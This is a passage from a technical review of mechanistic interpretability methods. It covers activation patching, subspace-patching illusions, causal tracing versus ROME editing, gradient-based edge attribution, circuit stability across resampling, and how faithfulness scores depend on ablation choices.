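When layers are patched one at a time, layer 3 has the largest effect. A three-layer window spreads that effect over layers 2 to 4 and moves the peak to layers 7 and 8. A five-layer window moves the peak to layer 5, which has no effect when patched alone, because only the window centered there includes both layer 3 and layer 7.

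The shorter windows at the ends also distort the results by shifting peaks away from the first and last layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* plots the peak layer for each of several hundred facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. With a window of ten, the value at layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore tends to have a higher value than layers 1 to 4, regardless of where the effect originates. As the researchers narrowed the window, clusters of peaks moved from layer 5 towards layer 1, and from layer 24 towards layer 28.

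Window width sometimes makes little difference. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its single-layer patching of Qwen3-VL-4B with three-layer windows and found the same pathways. This useful check takes no more patched runs than the original sweep. A paper that relies on windows should plot the single-layer curve next to the windowed one and state the window width and how it handled windows at the first and last layers.

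### Directions inside a component

An attention head or MLP layer usually carries several kinds of information at once. Many researchers think that models represent each kind as a direction, or a subspace of a few dimensions, in the space of a component's activations. To patch one direction, the experimenter changes the activation along it and leaves the rest alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v$$

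Here $h$ is the activation in the run that receives the patch, $h'$ is the activation from the other run, and $v$ is the unit vector along the direction. A common way to find $v$ is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that changes the output as intended when patched.

#### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't seem to use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

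$$h = (x, 0, x) \qquad\qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit passes the signal on. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant (zero for every input).

Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected first unit and the dormant second unit, also gives an output of 5. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The runs differ along $v$ only because of the disconnected unit, but the patch also changes the dormant unit, which affects the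 output.

The MLP layers of a transformer have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the phenomenon in the IOI task. They patched between prompts that differ only in whether "Mary" or "John" comes first in the opening clause, to make the model attend to the wrong position and answer "John". They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP, which has no significant role in the published circuit, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction. For the residual stream, this was the part that doesn't affect where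 the three Name Movers attend.

| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP 8, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

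Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect in the MLP depended on its disconnected part, but in the residual stream the direction worked nearly as well without that part.

The MLP patch seldom changed the answer itself in this experiment. It did so more often in a factual recall test on GPT-2 XL, where Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a pair of facts to switch the model's answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". In that test, patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the logit difference.

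Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and could find a direction with an even stronger effect than the original one. This is strong evidence that such a direction can exist without the MLP having learned anything about the task. It is also part of why they consider one defence of the original direction unlikely, namely that the layer contains two opposing signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. They concede that the mathematics allows this.

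#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They accept that the directions exist but regard them as facts about a network's geometry. Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the three-unit network. The third unit is clearly the right one to patch, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects the third unit.

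That calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expect to make the discrepancy larger. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, and the output is 5 again. But rescaling has the same effect on the illusory direction, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, whichever version is right. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the two learned directions gave clearly different results.

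Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They argue that a flip rate of 4.2% shows a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that their own studies routinely reach much higher rates, such as 85%. But a low flip rate is weak evidence that relevant structure is absent. When they trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8, none of the directions flipped any answers, even though two of those heads belong to the IOI circuit.

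Their objection to the factual recall test is stronger. A direction trained and tested on the same single pair of facts may do nothing more general than produce one particular answer. The IOI direction doesn't have this problem, because Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names and sentence templates.

#### Comparing the part with the whole

In recent work, Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If a patch is small enough for the model to respond roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the IOI example, patching the learned direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%, so patching the rest of the activation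 would increase it by about 55%.

DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, its median score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input instead of maximizing the effect. This removed most of the excess just before the output in fourteen models. With the usual objective, DAS also reported effects at places inside the network where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

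Patching the whole activation has been proposed as the reference for any learned direction because it involves no training. Reporting this patch should be standard, although it would miss two real signals in a component if they cancelled each other. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position, and checking separately which components write to the direction and which read from it.

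### Localization and editing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which MLP layer to edit with their method, ROME. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

For each fact, the researchers traced the MLPs with a window of five layers and scored each layer by its largest effect over all tokens. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers and measured the increase in that answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this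 to 94.8%.

These figures need some care because ROME succeeded at almost every layer, which left tracing very little variation to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But the relation was also weak on a harder measure, whether the edit carried over to paraphrases of the prompt. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Tracing added the most, but still only about 3 percentage points, on an artificial task in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, as in tracing.

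Causal tracing measures which activations carry a fact during one run, whereas editing tests where a change in the weights can override it, so the study doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where information is. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer may outweigh what other layers contribute. The result does undermine a common form of validation, in which researchers edit the place they have located and treat success as confirmation, because an edit somewhere else might have worked just as well.

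Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction in the MLP's hidden activation. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's success fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. Edits may therefore work through dormant pathways in layers that don't store the fact.

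Later work gives further reasons not to rely on one traced layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three prompt wordings. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "in the city of" and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". This is only one fact, but the differences are larger than many of the distinctions papers draw between layers.

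Tracing may still be a reasonable guide to the general region to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested edits directly and found that they worked best at the last subject token and in early to middle layers, as tracing would suggest. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so the researchers chose where to edit by testing edits. The editing method *Moir* (2026) still relies on tracing and edits the six adjacent layers with the largest summed effect. In Qwen3-8B, the tracing peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so analysts who rely on tracing have to repeat it for each version of a model.

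## Turning patching scores into a circuit

The choices so far determine the score of one component or connection on one pair of prompts. A published circuit covers a whole task, so the analyst has to reduce a very large number of scores to a short list of parts. Automated studies usually do this in four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of patching each edge (a connection from one component to a later one) on each pair of prompts.
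2. Average each edge's scores over all the pairs.
3. Keep the edges with the largest averages, using either a cut-off or a fixed number of edges.
4. Prune any edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output.

Patching scores are continuous, but each edge is either included in the final circuit or left out, so two analysts with nearly identical average scores can report different circuits.

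### Estimating effects from gradients

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one separately on 1,000 pairs of prompts takes more than 32 million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

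$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the clean and the corrupted run, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$, taken in the clean run. The formula is the first-order term of a Taylor series. It multiplies the change a noising patch would make by the gradient of the metric at the clean activation. Scoring all the edges for a pair of prompts takes one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass.

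The EAP estimate is exact only if the metric responds linearly to the patch. On the Python docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores matched exact patching effects fairly weakly ($R^2$ = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large.

EAP's estimate is worst where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric equals an activation up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching the corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge 0.

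*Have Faith in Faithfulness* addresses this with integrated gradients. The resulting method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, $x$ (clean) and $x'$ (corrupted):

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

The paper uses $m = 5$. If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the embeddings, the five blends put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other four points, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This score is still too small, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

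The estimator also limits the choice of metric. KL divergence from the clean output is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because most of its gradients come from blended prompts.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, EAP-IG scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8 on all six tasks. But on IOI with logit difference, circuits built from exact scores soon recovered over 80% of the model's performance, while those built from EAP or EAP-IG scores levelled off at about 60%. It therefore makes sense to use an approximation to find candidates and then patch those exactly. Syed and colleagues got better results on the docstring task by running EAP first and then a search based on exact patching.

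### How much scores vary between prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats a circuit as a statistical estimate, computed from a sample of prompts and liable to change if the sample does. The researchers first measured how much an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. On the "greater than" task, the standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching and often larger than the mean with EAP. The pattern on IOI was similar.

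Averages can still be reliable when scores vary this much. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the standard error of their average is 10% of the mean over 100 independent prompts and about 3% over 1,000. Errors of this size matter little for an edge far above the cut-off, but they matter a lot where many edges have nearly the same average, because a small change can reorder them.

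Some averages are so close to zero that their sign depends on which prompts are sampled. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of IOI prompts and found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others, so the same edge could seem to help in one analysis and hurt in another.

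### How a cut-off magnifies small differences

In a hypothetical model with three heads, A, B and C, each head reads from the input and writes to the output. An analyst scores the six edges on two samples of prompts and keeps the edges that score at least 0.30.

| Edge | Score, sample 1 | Score, sample 2 | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input → A | 0.80 | 0.80 | Kept | Kept |
| A → output | 0.60 | 0.60 | Kept | Kept |
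| Input → B | 0.50 | 0.50 | Kept | Pruned |
| B → output | 0.31 | 0.29 | Kept | Below cut-off |
| Input → C | 0.45 | 0.45 | Pruned | Kept |
| C → output | 0.29 | 0.31 | Below cut-off | Kept |

Only two scores differ between the samples, each by 0.02. After the cut-off, the two samples' edge sets share four of six edges, a Jaccard index of 0.67. In sample 1, head C is no longer connected to the output, so pruning also removes the edge from the input to C. The same happens to head B in sample 2. After pruning, the circuits share only two of six edges, an index of 0.33, and one analyst reports heads A and B while the other reports A and C.

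Pruning can have much larger effects in a real model. When *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested EAP on subject–verb agreement (predicting "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), pruning removed every edge from the circuits with a target of 100 or 200 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges.

Analysts also differ in how they select edges. They can take the highest-scoring edges, or use a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the best edge leading into a component already in the circuit. They can rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, which keeps edges that hurt task performance, or by the signed value, which discards them. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. The totals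 rose significantly, but the circuits reproduced the model's behavior only slightly better, which suggests that errors in the scores matter more than a poor search.

### What happens when the prompts change

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tests how this affects real circuits by running EAP-IG on three tasks (IOI, "greater than" and subject–verb agreement) in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The paper uses 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are left out. It also uses newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

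| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
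| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on agreement come from a circuit with a single edge. Without that row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

The researchers suggest that the general mechanism survives a change of prompts better than the individual edges survive resampling. This comparison is doubtful. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the first two columns should roughly agree if the datasets are equally large. On IOI, however, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is very unlikely to cause such a gap, so something else probably differed between the two experiments. Part of the reason may be that the study took an existing IOI dataset from one source and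 its prompt generator from another.

That 66% also affects how to interpret the low overlaps. The selection procedure started with 30 edges and added more only until some path connected the input to the output, whether or not the resulting circuit could do the task. After pruning, most circuits had fewer than 35 edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aimed for circuits with 1–2% of all edges (325 to 650 in GPT-2 small) and at least 85% of the model's performance. The bootstrap results show that very small circuits from this procedure are unstable, especially in the Llama models, but they are weaker evidence that circuits that reproduce the model well are also unstable.

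### What happens when the method changes

The same study kept the data fixed and ran seven versions of the analysis on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The versions differed in the estimator, the replacement values, and whether they combined scores by sum or by median. The study then measured how much each version's circuit overlapped with the median circuit of the seven. One version had an overlap of only 0.086 on the "greater than" task, and the lowest overlap on IOI was 0.071, but no version fell below 0.53 on agreement.

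Given the circuit sizes, an index of 0.086 means that the two circuits share 3 of their 35 distinct edges, and 0.071 means that they share 1 of 14. The "greater than" comparison is between circuits of 10 and 28 edges, so its index could be at most 0.36, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

Such a comparison can be misleading. For the base Llama model on IOI, a circuit of 448 edges had an overlap of only 0.016 with a median circuit of 7 edges, even though the large circuit contained every edge of the small one (7/448 ≈ 0.016).

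In GPT-2 small, the researchers varied several choices at once and collected 330 circuits for the "greater than" task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the methods were consistent in leaving out most edges. The edges they included varied much more. Only 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar dependence on method using 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks. Their circuits were larger and made up of heads and MLPs instead of edges. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so switching methods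 changed its circuits more than switching tasks did.

### What more prompts can and cannot fix

Circuits can differ because of sampling noise, because analysts made different choices, or because the model contains several circuits that meet the criterion equally well, and each cause has a different remedy.

Using more prompts reduces sampling noise, but the standard error of an average shrinks only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. A better estimator can also help. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope, even if nearly all of the change happened at one step. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies the slope at each step by the activation's change during that step. Across four separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found with this method overlapped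 at least as much as those found with EAP-IG.

Another option is to drop edges with uncertain scores. Nikankin and colleagues computed each edge's average score on ten bootstrap datasets and kept the edge only if a 95% confidence interval lay clearly on one side of zero. Their interval is about a third as wide as it should be, because they divided the spread of the bootstrap averages by the square root of the number of datasets, when that spread already measures the uncertainty of the average. The filter therefore keeps some edges that a proper 95% interval would exclude.

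Some apparent noise comes from the mix of prompts. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. When a dataset contains both groups, each resample changes their proportions, which may push edges across the cut-off. Adding prompts makes the proportions more stable, but the result is still an average of two circuits and may describe neither. Analysing the templates separately avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues also argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since the possible templates are practically unlimited. Their argument depends on whether circuits with different edges also work differently, and in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* they often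 didn't.

Using more prompts doesn't remove differences caused by the analyst's choices. For example, EAP-IG and relevance patching estimate different quantities, regardless of the number of prompts. Bootstrapping can't reveal these differences because it applies the same analysis to every resample.

A more fundamental problem is non-identifiability, which means that the criterion for a good circuit may not single out one circuit, even with unlimited data and exact measurements. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations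 of its neurons as logic gates.

The researchers tested every circuit directly, so this result involves no approximation and no sampling noise in the scores. But the criterion was lenient, because a circuit only had to give the right answers with everything else removed. Stricter tests would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. The count also fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, so a language model that performs many tasks may have fewer alternative circuits. Larger networks, however, had far more valid explanations than smaller ones. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

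Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any circuit that lets them do so. But an analyst who claims that the model computes XOR by a particular route needs to rule out the other routes.

Unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* acknowledges. Stable circuits don't rule it out either, because a search that always breaks ties the same way could return the same one of the 85 circuits every time, with a Jaccard index of 1.

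### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 a good standard?

The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. In the study's own bootstrap results, only the circuit with one edge meets this threshold.

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means they share about 89% of their edges. Circuits of 20 edges can differ in two edges and still pass (18/22 = 0.82), but not in three (17/23 = 0.74). Circuits of three edges fail if they differ in one. Very large circuits can pass too easily, since two circuits that each contain the whole model always have an index of 1. The index is therefore hard to interpret without the circuits' size and the overlap expected by chance.

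The right threshold also depends on the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of parts that appeared in at least half of all the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLPs but 3.9% for individual neurons.

A mean can also hide two distinct circuits. If half the resamples give one circuit, the other half give another, and the two circuits have an overlap of 0.65, the mean pairwise overlap is about 0.82 and the result passes. This matters in practice because the bootstrap overlaps for GPT-2 small sometimes had more than one peak. A plot of the pairwise overlaps would reveal the problem, but running more than 100 resamples would only make the estimate of the mean more precise.

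The most serious objection is that the index counts every edge equally, a limitation the study mentions. Losing the strongest edge in a circuit lowers the index as much as losing one that barely reached the cut-off. In the example with heads A, B and C, the index was 0.33 although the scores had hardly changed. A weighted version, which adds up the smaller of each edge's two scores and divides by the sum of the larger ones, gives 2.93/2.97, or 0.99. The weighted index shows that the scores are very stable, while the unweighted one shows that the list of edges isn't. Reporting both makes it clear that the disagreement is confined to edges near the cut-off. Others can compute weighted measures only if papers publish their edge scores, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* recommends.

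Falling below the 0.8 standard is a useful warning about a circuit, but meeting it is weak evidence that the circuit is right. Reporting how often each edge appears across resamples is more informative because it shows readers which edges are stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

*CIRCUS* (2026) applies the same idea to the pruning threshold. It prunes edges at many thresholds, using one set of scores, and gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of thresholds it survives. This requires no new model runs, but the stability score depends on which thresholds the analyst includes, and a narrow range would make almost every edge look stable.

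## Testing whether the circuit reproduces the model

A circuit can come out the same on every resample and still be unable to do the task. To check, analysts ablate everything outside the circuit, run what remains, and compare its output with the full model's. Faithfulness is how closely the two match. For IOI, Miller and colleagues express it as the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

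$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}}{LD_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means that the circuit favours the right name by as much as the full model does. A negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong name, and a score above 100% means that ablating the rest of the model increased the preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% because their circuit's average logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56.

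### The choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller and colleagues classified seven published studies by six choices. The same choices define a test of a finished circuit: granularity, component type (node, edge or path), ablation value, token positions, direction (removing or restoring the clean signal) and set of components (the circuit or everything else).

The last two combine into four different tests.

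| Prompt | Patch | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted activations in the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Clean activations in the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Corrupted activations everywhere else | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Clean activations everywhere else | The behaviour stays absent |

The tests in the second and third rows both compare the circuit with the full model, but the third row's test is stricter if the analyst ablates edges. Restoring a circuit's nodes in a corrupted run lets their clean signal travel along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting all of those edges prevents this.

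### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a head outputs 11 when the first name in the sentence is the right answer and 9 when the second is. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over a set of prompts, here 10. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt, which is either 11 or 9.

Zero ablation removes the information about which name is right, but it also removes the constant 10, which later layers may depend on. Wang and colleagues rejected it for this reason. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies. Resample ablation also keeps the constant and always supplies a value the head actually produces, but that value may indicate the wrong name.

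Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". One of Miller and colleagues' retests shows how much spoofing can matter. They tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they resample-ablated it, accuracy was 0% because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation but did much better under mean ablation. The 0% doesn't refute the study that proposed the circuit, because that study was looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for a complete circuit.

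### The IOI circuit retested

Wang and colleagues ablated nodes by replacing their activations with means over ABC prompts, and they distinguished between token positions. Miller and colleagues changed these settings and a few others.

| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| All token positions instead of specific ones | Lower |
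| More ABC prompts in the average | Higher |
| Prompts with the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John") instead of second | Higher |
| Average of percentages instead of percentage of averages | Substantially higher |

Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The difference between mean and resample ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The size of the averaging set also matters. Wang and colleagues had only about seven ABC prompts per template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues added more.

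Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of edges and specific positions. The median score when testing with both was well over 100%, which is the most troubling result for the published circuit. The 87% comes from testing a looser claim about which heads matter at which positions, not how they connect.

Conmy and colleagues had already built an edge-level version of the circuit, with 1,041 edges. On their prompts, its logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. They used resample ablation and did not distinguish between positions, two settings that lower the score in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

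The directions of the effects in the table don't carry over to other circuits. For the circuit that completes Python docstrings, distinguishing between positions lowered the score, which suggests that its discoverers left out positions that matter. Switching from nodes to edges lowered the docstring score under resample ablation but raised the IOI score. An analyst therefore can't predict the score from one method by adjusting the score from another.

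### Averages and single prompts

The order of averaging looks like a technicality, but two prompts are enough to show its effect.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 89% or 137.5% |

Dividing the average logit differences gives 2/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Depending on the calculation, the same circuit appears to fall short of the model or to exceed it by more than a third.

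The ratio of averages gives prompt 1 eight times the weight of prompt 2, because the model's logit difference is eight times as large there. The average of ratios weights them equally, so prompts on which the model barely prefers the right answer can dominate. If the model's logit difference on prompt 2 were 0.01 instead of 0.5, that prompt would score 10,000% and the average would be about 5,000%, while the ratio of averages would be 99.8%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The percentage also loses its meaning when the model favours the wrong name, because a circuit that gets such a prompt right receives a negative score.

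Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, which is the safer of the two. It can still fail when the model's average is small. On the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 0.48 in the full model and −1.6 in a circuit of 37 edges, which gives a score of about −330%.

The ratio of averages can also hide errors that cancel. If the model's logit difference is 4 on both of two prompts and the circuit's is 7 on one and 1 on the other, the score is 100%, although the circuit is off by 3 each time. Something like this happens with IOI. Under node-level mean ablation, the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Extreme outliers can't explain this spread, because the middle half excludes them.

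Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the circuit approximates average behaviour well but is a poor approximation for any individual prompt. Miller and colleagues make the weaker claim that it fails for many prompts. Reporting the average absolute gap in logits alongside the percentage would reveal errors that cancel in the average, and it requires no division. KL divergence also prevents this cancellation because it is never negative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines faithfulness as the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions at the last position, so a lower value means a more faithful circuit.

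### Faithful circuits that leave parts out

Even a reliable score near 100% wouldn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. It was more faithful than the circuit they published, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, or about 97% of it. They preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one diverged much more from the model when they knocked out the same heads in the circuit and the model, whether random sets or whole groups.

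*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore pairs faithfulness with a measure called kill, the effect of noising the circuit itself. Kill reaches 1 when noising the circuit does as much damage as patching every component under study. A circuit with high faithfulness and low kill can do the task, but the model can also do it without that circuit, perhaps because of backup components outside it.

Faithfulness and necessity gave conflicting results in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting language models to languages with little training data. The study normally replaces heads with their average activations and uses zero ablation as a check. Under zero ablation in Llama-3B, a control set of "near-zero" heads had the highest faithfulness for several languages, but removing those heads did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing all the other heads may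 have removed interference. High faithfulness under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence for a circuit unless the analyst also tests necessity.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits is a more basic check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

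Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so a low score could mean that either the proposed circuit or the test is wrong. Models compiled with Tracr avoid this uncertainty because their programs are known. Miller and colleagues examined one that outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4.

This model uses the edge from the input to the second layer's attention head only to get each token's position. The positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation erases the information and makes the output wrong. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, even though the model and its program are completely known.

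Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their "ground truth" and tested whether three automated methods could recover the circuit. They scored the methods on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With resample ablation, their own edge-removing algorithm, ACDC, scored 0.679 on this model and 0.200 on another compiled model that reverses lists. With zero ablation, it scored 1.000 on both.

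Miller and colleagues addressed the mismatch by keeping resample ablation and removing from the ground truth the edges that it doesn't require. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues also adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes, which may explain part of those methods' improvement. ACDC already worked with edges, so its improvement is the clearest evidence that the mismatch had prevented perfect recovery.

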